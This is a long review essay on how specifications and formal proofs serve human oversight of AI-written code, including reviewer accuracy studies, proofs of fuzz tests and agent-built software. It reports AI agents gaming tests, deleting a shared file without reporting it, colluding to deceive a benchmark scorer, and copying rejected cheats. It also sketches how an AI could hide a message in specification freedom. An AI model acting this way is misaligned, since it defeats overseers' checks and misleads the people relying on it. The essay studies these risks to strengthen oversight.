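Some errors come from the notation. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began *Little Tricky Logic* after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing linear temporal logic at a research talk, and neither the speaker nor the audience, some of whom knew the logic, noticed. They then surveyed students on a university logic course and researchers who had used the logic before. These are the shares of wrong translations in the three later rounds:

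| | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| English into formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Many people misunderstood "until". `Red U Green` means that the green light comes on at some point and the red light stays on until then. About half of the students in the larger group and 9 of the 11 in the smaller one thought the formula also allowed red to stay on forever with green never coming on. Others thought red has to go off when green comes on, although the formula allows both to be on at once.

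The English word "until" encourages the confusion. In lecture slides, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) contrast "The robot won't leave the dock until its battery is full" with "The robot's motor is always on until it reaches the destination". Most people would take the second sentence to mean that the motor stops at the destination, whereas the robot in the first may well stay in its dock after its battery is full. The formula `x U y` doesn't specify whether x continues to hold once y becomes true.

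The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out "always". The arbiter property `G (req2 → F gnt2)` requires the arbiter to eventually grant every request from device 2. Without the G, it covers only a request at the first tick. If device 2 makes no request then, the property holds whatever the arbiter does later. People make the same mistake when reading formulas, by assuming an "always" that isn't there. Greenman and colleagues showed people a formula meaning that if red is on now, it will be on three steps from now, and several took it to apply at every step.

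People misread formulas about half as often as they miswrote them, so having an AI write the formulas and people review them should help. But these were short formulas about three lights, and even the researchers misread about one in seven. The notation isn't the only difficulty, since Siu's participants did no better with an English translation. *Reasoning about formal software specifications* (Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot, 1996) reported an early experiment in which many of the wrong inferences people draw from everyday language also occurred when they reasoned about formal specifications.

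### Programmers reviewing AI-written postconditions

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) studies a task much closer to ordinary programming than a robot game in temporal logic. In the study, 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, saw short functions from HumanEval with postconditions that GPT models had written. They judged whether each postcondition was correct, meaning that it never rejects a right output. They could see the function's description and code, and were to assume that the code was right.

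Participants recognised 74 percent of the correct postconditions but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident about both. At these rates, if one in five postconditions were wrong, about 15 percent of those people approved would be wrong. Experience with Python or with writing postconditions made no measurable difference. The experiment was originally about explanations, and the researchers noticed the gap in accuracy only during the analysis, but it is large and matches the approval bias that Siu and colleagues found.

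The gap was widest for a function that returns the elements two lists share, in order and without repeats. The incorrect postcondition keeps every element of the first list that also occurs in the second, including repeats. For [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the postcondition requires [1, 1]. Only 10 percent of the programmers who saw the incorrect postcondition rejected it, while 92 percent of those who saw the correct version accepted it.

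That "correct" version requires every returned element to be in both lists, and the result to be in order without repeats. An empty list always satisfies this, just as it satisfied the specification in Lahiri's survey that experts had labelled "strong". The accuracy figures therefore measure how well people notice postconditions that are too strict, which a failed proof would also tend to expose. A proof would not expose postconditions that are too weak. For those, the researchers asked people to rate how completely each postcondition described the function, and compared the ratings with the share of deliberately inserted bugs the postcondition could catch. Kaufman and colleagues conclude that developers have an intuitive understanding of completeness, but the correlation was only 0.18, which is too low to rely on.

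Many tools add a plain-English explanation to help the reviewer. In this experiment, explanations did not improve accuracy, even when they matched the postcondition exactly. When the explanation left out one of the postcondition's conditions, accuracy was 54 percent, compared with 63 percent with no explanation. That difference may be due to chance, but programmers given the incomplete explanations were significantly more confident. They could also see the postcondition itself, so someone who reads only a summary of a specification is probably at greater risk of being misled.

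Catching a mistake took longer than missing it, 123 seconds against 97 on average. The researchers also listened to ten more programmers thinking aloud. When these programmers decided a postcondition was wrong, they usually had a counterexample, but in most of those cases they looked for one only after something else made them suspicious. Twelve of the 50 judgments relied partly on intuition, and seven of those twelve were wrong.

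### Judging examples instead of formulas

TiCoder shows users inputs on which candidate programs disagree, without using formulas. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) tested it with 15 people in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*. Nine of them came from academia, according to the study's list, though Lahiri calls the participants professional developers.

Each participant did three small programming tasks, each with a different assistant. Every task began with five programs, four of them faulty versions written by GPT-3.5, and the participant had to find the correct one or say that there was none. The assistants differed in what they asked first:

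| What the participant did before choosing | Correct choices | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, only reviewed the programs | 40% | 328 seconds |
| Judged whether two example outputs were right | 84% | 284 seconds |
| Supplied the right output for two inputs | 64% | 254 seconds |

Only the improvement from 40 to 84 percent was statistically significant. Participants also found the work much less demanding when they had examples, and it took them no longer.

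This is the most encouraging result in these experiments, although some of the gain comes from having fewer programs to review. TiCoder removes programs that contradict the user's answers, so people who judged the examples correctly had only three or four programs left to choose from. The examples also gave them a starting point for testing. The experiment had only three tasks and 15 people, which is too few to separate these effects.

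People were good at rejecting bad examples. One task asked for a function that accepts only two groups of lowercase letters joined by an underscore, and everyone who saw the claim that it should accept "Hello_world" rejected that claim. Accepting an example is weaker evidence of understanding. In another task, the function had to find the smallest whole number, starting from 0, that is missing from a list. When the assistant proposed 0 as the answer for [1, 2, 4, 6], everyone agreed. Half of those who had to work out the answer themselves said 3. Fakhoury and colleagues acknowledge that people might not have objected if the assistant had proposed 3.

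When a user answers a question wrongly, TiCoder discards every correct program, so the researchers recommend letting users skip questions they are unsure about. Checking examples also leaves all other inputs unchecked.

The same approach could work for temporal logic. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a method in which people label example sequences of events and answer questions in plain language, and software works out the formula. The method has not yet been tried on human users.

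### Reading the specification or the code

These experiments don't show whether people find more errors by reading a specification than by reading the code, which is what overseers would most like to know. None of them had people check the same function both ways. The 40 percent for reviewing code in the TiCoder study and the 49 percent for spotting incorrect postconditions can't be compared directly, because they come from different tasks with different odds of guessing right.

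Two other studies from 2026 offer indirect evidence. In *Viverra*, crowdworkers answered ten multiple-choice questions about C programs and did better on eight of them when given plain-English comments stating facts that a tool had proved about the code. However, each question was about one of the proved facts, so the comments may have supplied the answer. In *SpecSyn*, people with some training in Frama-C rated specifications of 14 C functions without knowing their source, and they rated the AI-written ones about as highly as the reference versions. If reviewers miss half of the faults in a postcondition, similar ratings don't show that the specifications are equally good.

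The experiments may underestimate how well careful professionals check specifications. Participants typically spent a minute or two on each case, had no personal stake in the requirement, and in most of the studies had no tools for trying a specification on test cases. But the specifications were also far shorter than real ones, and because about half of them were wrong, participants may have been more alert than a reviewer at work who has approved fifty good ones in a row. CLEVER's reviewers had more time and knew Lean, but they missed many faults.

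*AuXSpec* (2026) reports a more favourable result. People reviewed a test set of 300 problems, each with a formal postcondition and a second version that a computer can run. Reviewers and proof attempts together exposed 14 errors in the specifications. Reviewers alone found nine of these. In these cases, both versions contained the same mistake, so a machine had already proved that they agree. Proof attempts exposed the other five errors, and the reviewers had caught three of those. These five are a fairer test of the reviewers than all 14, because the total leaves out any errors that everyone missed.

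## What happens when AI agents implement a specification

In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem avoided writing specifications by reusing fuzz tests, which many projects already had. A fuzz test is a small program that feeds random bytes to a software library and checks whether it crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project collects these tests for open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the two companies turned the tests into theorems, which Claude then proved.

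### Proofs that a program never crashes

Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe the procedure, although they had no part in the project and are critical of it:

1. A compiler combines the library and its fuzz test into one program for RISC-V processors. It adds checks that stop the program if it uses memory it shouldn't or does something that C leaves undefined.
2. A tool combines this program with formal models of the processor and of Linux to generate a theorem, which states in essence that the fuzz test always passes.
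3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library. The tool then generates a new theorem for the patched program, and Claude proves that one.

A program can read the wrong memory and carry on with meaningless data, so the added checks make every such error count as a crash.

Claude completed proofs for 239 fuzz tests in 123 libraries and found hundreds of bugs while doing so. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which random testing is unlikely to reach. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). OpenNET also reports that a program of 18,000 processor instructions needed about 600,000 lines of Rocq, or 33 lines per instruction, and that the whole set of proofs has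 about 180 million lines.

The guarantee for each program is roughly this:

> For every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the program ends normally, without a memory error or a failed assertion, whatever the modelled operating system does and wherever it places the program's data.

An assertion is a check a programmer writes into the code. Some fuzz tests, for example, assert that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, and in those cases the proof also covers that property.

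The theorem applies to the patched library, compiled for RISC-V and running as a single thread. Most laptops and phones have other processors, which run different machine code. The 64-megabyte limit is easier to change, because the tool can generate a theorem with a higher limit for Claude to prove.

Anthropic and Theorem chose the property, but the people who wrote the fuzz tests had already chosen, for a different purpose, which parts of each library it would apply to. Nobody had to invent the specification "does not crash", since it means the same for a compression library as for an XML reader and almost everyone wants it. By contrast, the logic bugs that Anthropic studied break rules that differ between programs.

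It is also a very weak specification. A photo viewer that shows every picture upside down may never crash, and a program that quits as soon as it starts won't either. Because Claude could change the libraries, it could in principle have made a proof easy by removing whatever might fail. The researchers therefore penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and audited every patch.

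OpenNET reports that Claude went further with one component, proving that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows RFC 1950, the published standard for the format. That is a much stronger result, though it depends on the formal version of the standard being correct.

### What the fuzz tests leave out

Lim and colleagues object that a fuzz test usually calls a library in only one way. They illustrate this with an invented library that reads a stream in pieces. A program asks for 40 bytes of a 64-byte stream, and the library delivers them and remembers its position. The program then asks for another 40. The library should deliver the remaining 24, but it compares the request with the stream's total size instead of the number of bytes left, so it copies 40 bytes, the last 16 from beyond the end of the stream.

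The fuzz test for this library opens a stream, reads once and closes it. The bug can't occur in that sequence, so a proof that the test never crashes would be correct. Any program that reads twice could still trigger the bug.

Lim and colleagues then examined 29 of the libraries whose proofs are public. On average, the fuzz tests called 22.1 percent of the functions a library offers to other programs. The figure was 58 percent for zlib and 6.5 percent for the JSON parser cJSON. The count includes only functions that the tests call by name. Library functions call one another, so the proofs may cover more of the code than was counted. But a function can count as covered even when the proof deals with only one way of using it.

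Lim and colleagues' remedy is a test that turns its input bytes into any legal sequence of calls. AI agents work out the rules for legal sequences from the code and documentation, for instance that a program must open a stream before reading it, and people review the result. These tests call 89.3 percent of the functions on average, and running them has exposed new bugs. Proving them is harder, because a proof has to cover sequences of any length, and Lim and colleagues leave that as a challenge to others. They wrote no test for OpenSSL or Mbed TLS, two encryption libraries with more than 2,000 functions each, because the test would be too large for people to review properly.

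Even Lim and colleagues' short example has gaps. They present its new test as covering every legal use of an invented library, which accepts requests of up to 64 bytes. But the test sets the size of each request to the remainder of a number divided by 64, so it never requests more than 63 bytes. The original fuzz test always requested 64. The new test also never has two streams open at once, which Lim and colleagues list as a legal use. These gaps support their argument that the bottleneck has moved from how to prove to what to prove.

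### Bugs outside the proof of lean-zip

Claude's Lean version of zlib, lean-zip, has a theorem that decompressing a compressed file returns the original at every compression level. According to *log who watches the watchers*, ten agents built and proved lean-zip autonomously. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026) prints the theorem in full.

Claude then helped to fuzz the finished program. Bowne and Spindler (2026) report in *Formally Verified Code* that 105 million runs turned up two bugs, both outside the verified code. One was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs use for jobs such as managing memory. The other could make the program run out of memory.

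Neither bug contradicts the theorem. As with CompCert and the three distributed systems, the proved part behaved as proved, and the runtime bug was an ordinary coding mistake in the unproved code around it.

Agents can also prove properties of a model of a program instead of the program itself. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise an existing software kit, mostly in Lean, and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, welcome the result as a way to find bugs but deny that it settles whether the code is correct. Claude had written the model and the specification as well as the proofs, and a proof about a model applies to the real code only if the model matches the code.

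### A C compiler built against tests

Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic tried a large project without proofs in early 2026. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler in Rust over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines and can compile the Linux kernel for three processor families.

Nobody supervised the agents while they worked. Carlini focused on the tests, the feedback and the environment in which the agents ran. According to *Building a C Compiler with a Team of Parallel Claudes*, a summary of the project, the approach works only if the automatic checks are nearly perfect. This makes sense because, without supervision, agents would follow a wrong test as if it were a correct instruction.

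Analytics Vidhya's *Claude Agents Just Built a Fully Functioning C Compiler* reports that the compiler passed a large part of GCC's "torture test", a collection of awkward C programs. It can also compile the databases SQLite and Postgres. These demanding checks show that the compiler handles a great deal of real code, but not that it translates every program correctly. GCC has had far more testing, and Csmith still found 79 bugs in it. Carlini also could not fix every known limitation. *Link* (2026), another summary, quotes one of them, the lack of a compiler for the 16-bit code that PCs use early in starting Linux.

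Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler system, reviewed the compiler's code. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Willison quotes him as saying it resembles "a competent textbook implementation" more than an experimental research compiler. Lattner concludes that design and stewardship become more important as AI automates implementation. The project supports this only indirectly, because C's published standard and decades of tests already defined most of what the compiler should do.

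### Moving human review to the plan

GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026) presents a prototype for teams whose agents write more code than anyone can read. GitHub Next, GitHub's research group, developed it with Microsoft Research. An agent reads the existing code, asks the team what they want, and records the answers in a document that two reviewers must approve. The kit turns as much of the document as it can into a specification for Verus, a verifier for Rust, and checks the coding agent's work against it. It tests the parts it can't prove, such as an outside company's encryption library, and reports whether each result rests on a proof or on tests.

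GitHub Next gives the example rule "Only admin accounts get admin tokens", where a token is a digital pass. In Verus, the rule might look like this:

```
fn issue_token(account: &Account) -> (token: Token)
    ensures token.is_admin ==> account.is_admin
```

The `==>` means that if the token is an admin token, the account must be an admin account. A function that never issues an admin token satisfies this and locks every administrator out. Replacing `==>` with `<==>` ("if and only if") fixes that, but then suspended administrators get admin tokens too. The team has to decide what should happen in that case, and a good planning agent would ask.

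The designers know this danger and call it "vibe verification" when a model writes its own specification and proves something that rules out almost nothing. They warn that "a green checkmark on the wrong spec is worse than no checkmark." In their kit, people settle the intent, a second AI review looks for gaps, and the team decides how to resolve contradictions in the specification. This division of labor is sensible, but GitHub Next has not yet measured whether it works. The diagram that shows people spending less time on review is only an illustration. The reviewers approve plain language, so they may miss a condition that is lost in the translation to Verus.

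### Agents search for whatever passes

An agent writes some code, runs the checks, and tries again until they pass, so it can work from a specification that says nothing about method. It may also find a solution that passes only because the checks are weak. A compiler, by contrast, follows fixed rules whether or not anyone will test the result.

Specification gaming means satisfying the letter of a specification or test while defeating its purpose. Researchers often call it reward hacking when a score is involved. For example, the program-repair tool GenProg "repaired" a sorting program by making it return an empty list. Current models may take the same shortcut even though, unlike GenProg, they have information about what sorting is for.

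Suppose a company asks an agent to speed up a database. The tests save some records, read them back and time the whole run. Writing to disk takes most of that time, so the agent removes this step and keeps the records in memory. Every test passes and the database is many times faster, but the company loses its records the next time the machine restarts.

The company could add a rule that once the database confirms a record, the record must survive a restart. An agent could satisfy this by never confirming anything, so the specification also needs a time limit for confirmation. Someone also has to write a test that restarts the machine. Each repair closes one loophole that the company has to identify first.

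### Is the specification or the agent at fault?

In the database example, the tests omitted the main purpose of a database, but any competent programmer would have known it without a test.

Researchers who measure cheating by AI agents define it differently. Britain's AI Security Institute counts an action as cheating only if the model leaves the scope of its task or breaks an explicit rule. Under this definition, cheating is the agent's fault because the instructions were clear. The security company Gray Swan uses a broader definition in its reward-hacking test and also counts reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of the test's scenarios, in which an agent had to free up space in a cache that several teams shared. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without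 reporting the deletion.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the company launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. With Faisal's figures added, the results range very widely:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0–19.5% |
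| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

One model cheated almost eighty times as often as another on the same scenarios, so the difference comes from the models, and presumably from how their developers trained them, rather than from flaws in the tasks. Developers also appear able to change this. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, and every Gemini 4 model cheated much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash.

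The exact ranking is less reliable. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so its true rate could be close to GPT-6.2 Astra's or nearly equal to the best Gemini 4 model's. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but sells private evaluations to AI developers. Its scenarios are private, which keeps them out of training data but makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether each one is fair. These problems couldn't plausibly explain the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent.

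Unclear specifications don't fully explain cheating, since some models cheat even when the instructions explicitly forbid it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The strictest instructions listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating would count as failure. They reduced the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Four models seemed to cheat more under stricter instructions, but that may be chance, because each model apparently tried each task only once per set of instructions.

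Instructions can also encourage cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Of the agents told that work passing the visible tests is accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they could see a teammate's work. A person who gives that instruction has nearly said that the tests are the specification, and is partly to blame if an agent takes it literally.

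After seeing a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, 94 percent of agents cheated. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent did so. In projects like lean-zip and the C compiler, where many agents share their work, agents may copy a bad solution that a team lead rejected but left in the shared record. Faisal reports a similar incident in July 2026, outside a planned experiment, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive a benchmark's automatic scorer.

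Gaming needs both a loophole and an agent that exploits it, so work on either one helps. Suppose an agent completes 100 tasks whose checks each contain a loophole. At the rates on Gray Swan's tracker, GPT-6.2 Astra would exploit the loophole in about one task and Gemini 3.8 Flash in about 63. Closing half of the loopholes would prevent about 31 cases of gaming for Gemini 3.8 Flash and, on average, less than one for GPT-6.2 Astra.

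A well-behaved agent gives much less protection against errors in the specification that nobody has noticed. Before the KRACK attack was discovered, programmers followed the Wi-Fi standard in good faith and built vulnerable devices. An honest agent given the same standard could well have done the same.

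## Reviewing specifications as a form of scalable oversight

AI agents now write far more code than people can read. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people supervise AI work too large or too difficult to check directly. One proposal is for people to read only the specification while machines check the rest. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who would have to audit 5,000 lines of AI-written code for subtle bugs. If the agent also supplies a proof that a small kernel can check, the engineer needs to read only a 25-line formal specification.

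*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a workflow of this kind. A person asks for something in English, and an agent returns the code, a specification, a proof, tests, and certificates that help people review the formal statements. The paper calls this review "the one duty that remains human".

The proposal needs five things to be true:

1. The specification is much shorter than the code.
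2. People read it correctly.
3. It covers everything that matters, including what the system must not do.
4. Its environment assumptions hold when the system is in use.
5. The checker accepts only valid proofs.

### How well the conditions hold

A 25-line specification for 5,000 lines of code is 200 times shorter than the code, but the ratio varies a great deal. The seL4 specification is a little over half as long as the C code it describes. Reviewers must also read the definitions that the theorem depends on because, as *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) points out, a proof checker can't catch mistakes in them. If 25 lines refer to 500 lines of definitions, the specification is really 525 lines long.

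*Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026) shows the advantage of a short specification in a case study of online banking. Nobody inspected the code line by line. When the system grew from one-time to scheduled payments, the code became much longer, but the system's central conservation rule and its proof stayed the same. However, once specifications grew past a few pages, the AI sometimes dropped tasks or sections without saying so. The evidence that the programs worked is also weaker than a controlled test, because it came from people looking at simulation output.

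The second condition often fails. In the experiment with Python programmers, people caught only about half of the incorrect postconditions, even though each was just a few lines long.

Coverage is harder to judge, because a reviewer has to notice what is missing. For example, a program that sends every bank payment to the wrong customer still satisfies a rule that transfers never change the total amount of money. Some requirements also can't be expressed in the specification language. In *SWE-Proof*, this was true of a few real software issues, including one where a side effect depends on when a program loads a module.

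*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports on a large collection of security software that AI agents wrote and proved. The largest remaining risk was a specification that doesn't match the published standard it is based on. None of the project's checks covered the secrecy and authentication goals of IKEv2 and TLS, two protocols for encrypted connections. The KRACK attack exploited a similar gap in Wi-Fi. The paper also expects engineers to remain able to read and explain the code, which the simplest version of the proposal doesn't require.

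The fourth condition can hold at review and fail later, when someone moves the software to a new processor or network. The fifth is closest to being met, because several separately written kernels can now check a Lean proof. But a sound checker helps little if the agent can change what it checks. CryptoProver, the system in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026), lets an agent write an encryption library's internal specifications and proofs, but uses automatic gates to keep the contracts of the public functions fixed.

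### A correct PIN check that gives away the PIN

The following function compares a guess with a secret PIN:

```
method Check(guess: seq<int>, pin: seq<int>) returns (ok: bool)
  ensures ok <==> guess == pin
{
  if |guess| != |pin| { return false; }
  var i := 0;
  while i < |pin|
    invariant 0 <= i <= |pin|
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < i ==> guess[j] == pin[j]
  {
    if guess[i] != pin[i] { return false; }
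    i := i + 1;
  }
  return true;
}
```

The function satisfies the strongest possible postcondition on its result, which requires it to return "true" for the right PIN and "false" for everything else.

The PIN check also stops at the first wrong digit, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first digit is right. An attacker who can measure the time tries 0000, 1000, 2000 and so on, keeps the first digit of the guess that took longest, and then repeats the process for each remaining digit. Each digit takes at most ten guesses, so the attacker needs at most 40 guesses for a four-digit PIN instead of up to 10,000. The specification has no requirement about timing and no limit on the number of attempts.

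Comparing all the digits every time removes this leak. *Granite* (2026), a method for verifying processors, treats functional correctness and the absence of leaks as separate properties, though one theorem can establish both. Whether a program leaks also depends on the chip. *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) describes contracts that state what each processor instruction may reveal to an observer. A contract is sound for a chip if it accounts for every leak in the chip. A programmer can prove that `Check` reveals nothing under the contract, but if the chip leaks something the contract omits, an observer may still learn the PIN.

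A malicious AI could also exploit any freedom the specification leaves. If a sorting function may return records with equal keys in either order, each tied pair can carry one bit of a hidden message. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests demanding a proof that the answer is the only one the specification allows. The AI can then only give that answer or refuse, which communicates at most one bit, but few specifications of whole programs are exact enough for such a proof.

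### Ways to find errors in a specification

Suppose a shop wants a program that deletes customer accounts that haven't been used for a year. An AI drafts a short, clear but incorrect specification: after each run, an account remains if and only if it existed before and its owner logged in during the last 365 days.

The shop could have a second author write another specification from the same request and let a tool search for cases where the two disagree. If the second author counts a purchase as use, the tool may find Ann, who last logged in 14 months ago but paid for her monthly order last week. The first specification requires deleting her account, while the second requires keeping it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes using AI to generate such cases. *Beyond Code* (Burns, Elbaum et al., 2026), a report from a computing research workshop, recommends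 comparing diverse implementations. That can help here too, because if two programs provably satisfy the same specification but treat Ann differently, the specification leaves her case open.

Comparison assumes that the authors make different mistakes. Zietsman (2026) tested how far this holds for AI models reviewing code. Five short functions each broke a rule from a specialised field, and four models from three families reviewed each function five times without seeing the rule. All four missed the violation of a medical-coding rule in every run. Another function swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. Gemini caught this in every run, but the other three models never did, and Claude's reviews described the swapped values as the official ones all five times.

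The bugs were planted and chosen to be obscure, and two of the four models came from the same family. Newer models may know both rules. But as Zietsman points out, no amount of training data helps if the rule exists only in a company's unpublished policy. Using models from different developers makes shared mistakes less likely, but catching the mistakes they all make requires an outside reference.

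An AI can search the first specification for behaviour that it allows but the user would reject, instead of writing a second specification. For example, it might report that the shop's program could delete Bob's account while the shop still owes him a refund. A solver can confirm that the specification allows this, and the owner can see at once that it shouldn't. Ammann suggests choosing cases by how much they are likely to surprise the user.

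A critic has to predict what the user would object to and report what it finds. A team can test both by planting faults in specifications and counting how many the critic reports. *Enhancing Formal Software Specification with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a project in which an AI reviewed and refined the specification before anyone generated code. This approach took about a sixth as long as the other one tried, and the first program generated was a correct simulation. The result is promising, but it comes from a single case.

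People have limited patience for such cases, so TiCoder asks the user only about inputs on which candidate programs disagree. For the shop, one question about Ann may settle the meaning of "used". Lahiri says each question should yield as many correct specifications as possible. The method assumes that at least one candidate has the right reading. If every candidate counts only logins, the tool has nothing to ask. Lahiri also warns that producing enough varied candidates becomes expensive for large pieces of code.

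Other errors appear only when the program runs. The shop's specification assumes that the computer's clock is right. If the clock jumps to 2099, every account looks decades old, and the program deletes them all, as the specification requires. A runtime monitor could compare the clock with a second source, or stop the program if it is about to delete more than 1 percent of accounts. In machinery, a monitor can let an advanced controller run and switch to a simpler backup controller before the system reaches a state from which the backup could not return it to safety.

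Monitoring relies less on AI than the other methods do, because people can write a short monitor by hand and keep it where the agent can't edit it. They still have to work out in advance which assumption to check, and the alarm must come in time, for example by detecting the wrong clock before the deletion.

Finally, people can reuse properties that others have already examined. In 1999, Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett reported on more than 500 specifications for model checkers and found that most followed patterns they had already catalogued. One example in their paper, a rule that an elevator may pass a waiting passenger's floor at most twice, takes one sentence in English but a deeply nested formula in temporal logic. Kim cites their work as a precedent for property skeletons with blanks to fill in. A reviewer who trusts the pattern needs to check only what fills the blanks.

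How the agent fills in the blanks still matters. One of Kim's skeletons relates a count over a whole dataset to the counts of its parts. An agent can fill it in as "the total is at least the largest part" or as "the total is the sum of the parts". For parts with 10, 20 and 30 records, the first accepts any total of 30 or more, while the second accepts only 60. Both are true, so a proof won't show that the agent chose the weaker one.

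### How much a second check adds

Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that 20 percent of specifications are wrong and that human review catches 40 percent of those. Out of 1,000 specifications, 200 are wrong. Reviewers catch 80, the authors correct them, and the other 120, or 12 percent of the total, go into use.

A second check that catches 60 percent of wrong specifications, independently of the reviewers, finds 72 of the remaining 120. That leaves 48, or 4.8 percent:

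```
0.20 × (1 − 0.40) × (1 − 0.60) = 0.048
```

The multiplication is valid only if the second check does as well on the errors that people missed as on the ones they caught. Usually some errors are harder to see than others. In every row of this table, the second check would catch 120 of the original 200 wrong specifications, or 60 percent:

| Relation between the checks | Of the 80 that reviewers caught | Of the 120 that they missed | Wrong specifications left |
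|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 48 | 72 | 48 (4.8%) |
| Some shared blind spots | 60 | 60 | 60 (6%) |
| The second check finds everything reviewers find | 80 | 40 | 80 (8%) |

In the last row, the human review adds nothing, because the second check alone would also have left 80 errors. A team that tests the second check only on errors people have already found would measure a catch rate of 100 percent, even though the check catches a third of the errors people missed.

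The checks can also complement each other. A second check with the same 60 percent success rate would leave no errors if it happened to find exactly the 120 that reviewers missed. It therefore makes more sense to choose a method that misses different errors than people do, rather than simply the one with the best score. Zietsman cites a 2025 study by Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen in which models that voted on solutions tended to agree on the same plausible wrong answers. Choosing solutions for their diversity recovered up to 95 percent of the benefit that fully independent models would have brought.

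Writing more specifications can cancel the gain here too. If the organisation writes ten times as many, two independent checks leave 480 wrong ones, more than the 120 that review alone left before. The reviewers are also unlikely to keep catching 40 percent at that volume.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to use specifications to control what AI systems do in the world, as well as the code they write. Their "Guaranteed Safe AI" has three components:

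- The **world model** describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
- The **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- The **verifier** proves that the AI satisfies the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

In Zave and Jackson's terms, the world model is W and the safety specification is part of R. An AI managing a power grid might propose switching off a line. The world model predicts the possible loads on the other lines, and the specification requires that none of those lines overheat. The grid carries out the proposal only if the verifier approves it, and nobody has to understand how the AI arrived at it.

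Dalrymple and colleagues weaken the guarantee because the world model may be wrong. If the model fails with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for *n* steps is safe with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.1 percent, that lower bound is about 90 percent for 100 steps and 37 percent for 1,000. This is a good reason to approve an AI's actions for short periods and then check again.

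Problems with the specification are harder to dismiss. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person and the situation, and people disagree about borderline cases. The rule could instead forbid advice that the AI believes is harmful, but enforcing it would require a reliable way to read the AI's beliefs. A measurable proxy for harm may work until a capable AI optimises for it and finds actions that score well but still hurt people. The specification therefore has to be more accurate as the AI gets better at planning.

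Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* mainly argues, much as Smith does, that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. Engineers used formal verification to check for internal bugs in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the verification did not cover the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 percent of the risk of a Mars mission failing to software, so such proofs do not address the other roughly 80 percent.

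Another dispute concerns machines that make DNA. Dickson argues that predicting exactly how a new virus affects people would require simulating a whole human body for years, whereas one of the most advanced simulations in 2022 covered a single minimal cell for 20 minutes. Ammann replies that safety doesn't require an exact prediction. A conservative test could check only whether any of the virus's proteins might let it enter a human cell, and reject the sequence if so. Such a test would also block some useful gene therapies.

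Ammann's reply answers the demand for precision but doesn't produce a specification of harmless DNA, because Dickson also mentions sequences that someone inserts directly into human cells without a virus. Dalrymple and colleagues propose something more modest, a machine that provably can't make the pathogens on a given list. Engineers could specify that, but it wouldn't cover a pathogen missing from the list.

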